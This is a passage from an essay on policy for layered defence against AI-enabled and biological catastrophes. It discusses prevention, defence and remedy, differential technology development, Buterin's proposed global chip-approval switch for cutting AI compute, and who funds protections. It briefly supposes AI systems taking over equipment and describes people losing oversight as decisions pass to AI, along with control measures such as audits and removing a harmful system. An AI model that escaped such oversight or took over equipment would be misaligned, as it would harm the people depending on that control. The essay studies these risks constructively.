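Improving the layers can't bring this below about 10%, because they do nothing in the one case in ten when both are down.

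If each layer instead had its own separate one in ten chance of failing, the risk would be almost the same, about 18%, because in this example neither layer is good enough alone. Shared causes of failure matter much more when either layer alone could remove nearly all the risk. If each could keep the risk to 1% without the other, the overall risk would be at most 2% with separate causes of failure and about 10% with a shared cause.

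Prevention and defence could both fail from the same cause. A government that loses interest in biosecurity could cut laboratory inspections and vaccine research in the same budget. If one AI model both screens people who order DNA and looks for outbreaks in hospital records, a single flaw could disable both safeguards. Surprise may be the most serious shared cause, since neither restrictions nor defences would be ready for a capability that nobody forecast.

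Sherwood-Randall and colleagues arrange their plan for American biosecurity in layers that run from prevention through detection, attribution (working out who was responsible) and response to resilience. If all the layers need federal money every year, a budget cut could still make them fail together. Respirators already in a warehouse would remain available after a cut, at least until they expired, so they add more protection than their filtering ability alone would suggest.

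### Avoid, defend and remedy

One way to look for gaps between layers is to sort measures by where they act. Bernardi and colleagues do this for measures that still work after an AI capability has spread. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or costlier, defence stops the use from causing its first harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows. Avoidance overlaps with prevention as defined here.

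The scheme also covers harm that nobody intends. In one example, companies and governments hand more and more decisions to AI systems, until people can no longer oversee the important ones. Regulators could avoid this by limiting automation in high-stakes work until the systems prove trustworthy. They could defend against it by requiring human approval and audits and protecting whistleblowers. As a remedy, an agency could take a harmful AI system out of its decision-making role, much as competition authorities break up companies. But this works only if people still have the power to do it, so it could fail for the same reason as the other measures.

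Bernardi and colleagues want societies to repeatedly identify risks, choose responses, put them in place and measure the results. A companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, cites road safety as a success. Deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. The example is encouraging about adaptation in general, but drivers and engineers learned from decades of crashes that each killed a few people. Societies may not have the chance to learn about catastrophic misuse this gradually.

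Estonia, which suffered a national-scale cyberattack in 2007, emphasises remedy. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues, 2026) sets out a doctrine that aims to make attacks "non-decisive" rather than make the country invulnerable. The government would begin by choosing which services must never fail. This is a sensible goal for a small country facing constant cyberattacks, but it has no obvious equivalent for a pathogen that kills people before anyone responds.

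### Changing the order of inventions

A society can also try to develop protections before the dangers they address arise. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, called this differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. He doubted that a ban on a commercially valuable technology could be completely effective, but thought people could influence which technologies came first.

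*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into advice for governments and research funders. To follow the advice, they must be able to predict what a technology will do and change when it arrives. The paper finds that both are sometimes possible, and the main precedent it cites is clean energy.

*Differential Technology Development*, co-authored by Sandberg, distinguishes three kinds of helpful technology. A safety technology changes the dangerous thing itself, like the locks that stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without a code. A defensive technology reduces the harm from it without changing it, and a substitute makes it unnecessary. The paper also reviews past bans and finds that they tend to work when the technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide. Mirror life roughly fits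 that description for now, unlike downloadable AI models.

Sandberg thinks speeding up defences has the advantage that not everyone has to agree to it. If ten funders each have a 20% chance of backing a useful project, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. The same arithmetic makes restraint difficult, because if ten laboratories each have a 20% chance of starting a dangerous project, there is also an 89% chance that at least one will.

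His clearest example is encryption. A powerful quantum computer could break most of the encryption now in use, so cryptographers designed replacements before anyone had built one. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack that one of its AI models had found on some related mathematical problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, concluded in its initial assessment that the attack does not break the American standards, and advised organisations to keep switching to them. Starting early gave cryptographers time to test the replacements, though these protect only the organisations that have switched.

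People often disagree about which technologies are defensive. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) points out that Bostrom's original paper counted superintelligence as worth getting early because it could help control the dangers of nanotechnology, but he suspects that few people would classify it that way today. Bostrom also listed surveillance as reducing risk, while Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. A vaccine can also be used as a weapon if its owners deny it to an enemy.

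Nielsen concludes that funders should keep re-evaluating what they support and seek independent opinions. That seems right. His doubts apply much more to broad technologies than to simple ones. Cleaner indoor air, for example, would probably be of little use to an attacker.

### Defensive acceleration and its fallback

Vitalik Buterin's version of the idea, d/acc, adds the political condition that protections shouldn't give more power to a central authority. The d stands for defensive, decentralised and democratic, among other things. He thinks central authorities are often a source of risk themselves, and complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that COVID-19 was airborne. By his standard, filtered air is better than a surveillance system even if both would stop the same outbreak.

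In case very powerful AI arrives before the defences are ready, he also sets out how he would slow it down. He would start with legal liability for users of AI and the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it in a catastrophe, which would give every owner a reason to improve security. But this would be hard on a hospital that depends on its suppliers for updates, unless the law allowed for what the hospital could reasonably have done.

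If liability were not enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. In one design, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties, all signed an approval each week. Nobody could approve one chip without approving all of them, so governments could not exempt their own armies. Consumer devices would be unaffected.

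Better methods would gradually cancel out such a cut in computing power. If the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance fell during a pause as fast as its cost has been falling, by about 47% a quarter, a 90% cut would lose its effect in about 11 months and a 99% cut in about 22. Both would probably take longer, because researchers need computing power to find better methods. Buterin himself calls the measure a stopgap, because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do now.

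The all-or-nothing design would also stop any large AI system being used for defence, such as one finding software flaws or helping to design a vaccine. Manufacturers would have to build the mechanism into chips years before anyone needed it, so this kind of prevention takes as much preparation as a stockpile of masks.

### From an invention to a working defence

Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, thinks defensive acceleration is perhaps the most important strategy against extreme AI risks, but that its supporters neglect the hardest part. He says a government has to choose an area that matters, develop technologies that favour defence, and get them into defenders' hands. In his view, researchers often stop before the last step. They publish an AI tool that will supposedly speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers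 need it, know about it or can fit it into their work.

He is also strict about which tools count as defensive. AI that designs proteins helps drug developers and would-be attackers about equally. He argues that helping both sides equally is not good enough in a field that already favours attackers. He prefers methods for tracing an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it, because they are of no use to attackers and may deter those who fear punishment. They would do little to deter someone who expects to die or wants the credit.

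Commercial incentives can also work against protection. Moulange recalls that GlaxoSmithKline spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine, then largely shelved it in favour of a shingles vaccine that used the same technology. He also complains that scientists working on countermeasures often have worse access to AI than ordinary paying customers. OpenAI's biodefence programme and Anthropic's Project Glasswing have since partly addressed this complaint by giving some defenders privileged access.

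His most useful proposal is to run randomised trials of how much AI helps professionals who design countermeasures. Researchers have already tested whether it helps novices with laboratory work. The English care-home trial shows why such trials matter, since a laboratory test of the air filters would not have revealed that staff kept them on the lowest setting.

### Does anyone use the time?

Most preventive measures weaken as a technology gets cheaper, and most defences take years to build. Suppose that, in the earlier example with ten attempts a year, prevention works for five years and then fails, while defence is ready only from the sixth year. The chance of at least one catastrophe over the decade would be 94% with prevention alone and 95% with defence alone. With both it would be 53%, because each covers the years when the other is missing. If prevention lasted the full ten years, the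 combined figure would be 26%.

A delay is worth far more if people use it to build defences, and the record is mixed. According to Bernardi and colleagues, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H funded work to harden infrastructure before AI tools for finding software flaws were widespread. Large software companies used their early access to Claude Mythos Preview to repair a lot of code. But by the time a comparable model could be downloaded, open-source maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. In biology, the years after COVID-19 did not bring a faster route to an efficacy trial in the 2026 Ebola outbreak, and the United States cancelled mRNA projects in the meantime.

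Planning alone can use up much of an adaptation buffer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *100 Days Later* (2026) announces the results of a project on AI-enabled cyber disruption of services that keep people alive. The project began in September, drew on the experience of people who run such services, and is due to present its recommendations on 9 December. Recent estimates of how far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity range from four to seven months. A hundred days is about four-fifths of the shortest estimate and just under half of the longest, and the repairs still have to be made after that.

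Buterin is more hopeful about what people can do under pressure. He thinks a year of "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. The first COVID-19 vaccines, ready in under a year, give this some support. But many people were already dying when that work began. A pause that started before any disaster might not create the same urgency, especially if it made the danger feel more distant.

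In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that slowing change "can buy valuable time", but they object to protecting the status quo as a goal in itself. They favour a broad portfolio of defences in which aligning AI systems is only one part. They argue that resilience, the most neglected part today, should become central.

Kapoor and colleagues reason that highly capable models will remain widely available, while institutions will change more slowly than the technology. They would treat slow institutions as a problem to work on. For example, if someone argued that AI can't speed up medicine much because clinical trials take years, they would ask whether trials could be faster, perhaps by replacing some tests with computer simulations. This is a good way to think about vaccines, where trials took far longer than design. The essay announces a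 new research organisation, STABL, and states a position more than it tests one. Their critics doubt that institutions can speed up enough.

### Do visible defences weaken support for prevention?

A government that has stockpiled respirators might see less need to inspect laboratories. Peltzman (1975) argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* that drivers responded to safer cars by taking more risks. Nielsen describes a similar worry about Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which many analysts thought would make the United States more willing to strike first because it would have less to fear from retaliation.

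The effect would have to be large to make defence pointless. In the layered example, prevention alone leaves a 40% risk. If defence contains 80% of the attempts that get past prevention, the number of attempts prevention stops would have to fall from 90 to 50 before the risk returned to 40%. Support for prevention might fall that far after a few quiet years, but nobody seems to have measured whether biological or AI defences have any such effect.

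Climate policy is loosely comparable, since governments both cut emissions and adapt to warming. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. This shows that governments can fund both at once, but not whether spending on adaptation has weakened efforts to cut emissions. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about the opposite, that restrictions will become an excuse to neglect resilience, but the evidence for that is no better.

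### Who pays?

Protection that benefits everyone tends to attract too little money. Suppose an air filter costs a shop $1,000 a year and prevents $3,000 worth of illness, only $600 of it among the owner and staff. The owner loses $400 by installing it, though the town as a whole gains $2,000. A subsidy of a little over $400 would change the decision, and so would a rule that made owners pay for some of the infections they could have prevented.

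Early buyers can also make protection cheaper for later ones. Sandberg notes that the price of solar panels fell by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubled. If respirators followed the same pattern, their price would fall from $50 to $10 after roughly seven doublings, when the total shipped had grown about 150-fold. Nobody knows whether they would, and a rubber mask leaves less room for improvement than a solar panel did. But a large government order would at least show how far the price can fall.

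Private investors will fund defences that somebody wants to buy. In its introduction to a 2024 interview with Buterin, 80,000 Hours described a programme run by the company Entrepreneur First for start-ups in defensive technology. The programme paid founders' living costs for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000. Such programmes suit security software, which has paying customers, better than emergency stockpiles that may never be used.

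Buterin has promoted quadratic funding for goods without customers. A sponsor tops up small donations so that projects with many supporters get the most. In the simplest form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A project with a hundred donations of $1 would receive $10,000, while one with a single donation of $100 would receive only $100. Buterin acknowledges the common criticism that this becomes a popularity contest in which obscure but essential software gets nothing. Biological defences could easily have the same problem, since a new vaccine attracts more attention than the upkeep of ventilation systems.

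Philanthropy could supply much larger sums. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". That is at least 25 times what Snyder-Beattie thinks respirators, protected buildings and early detection might cost the United States. This makes it harder to call resilience neglected, but the commitment's value will depend on how broadly the foundation defines "resilience" and how quickly the money pays for working equipment. The foundation controls OpenAI, so a bad year for the company could reduce the money for defences just when a cheaper rival model was making them more necessary.
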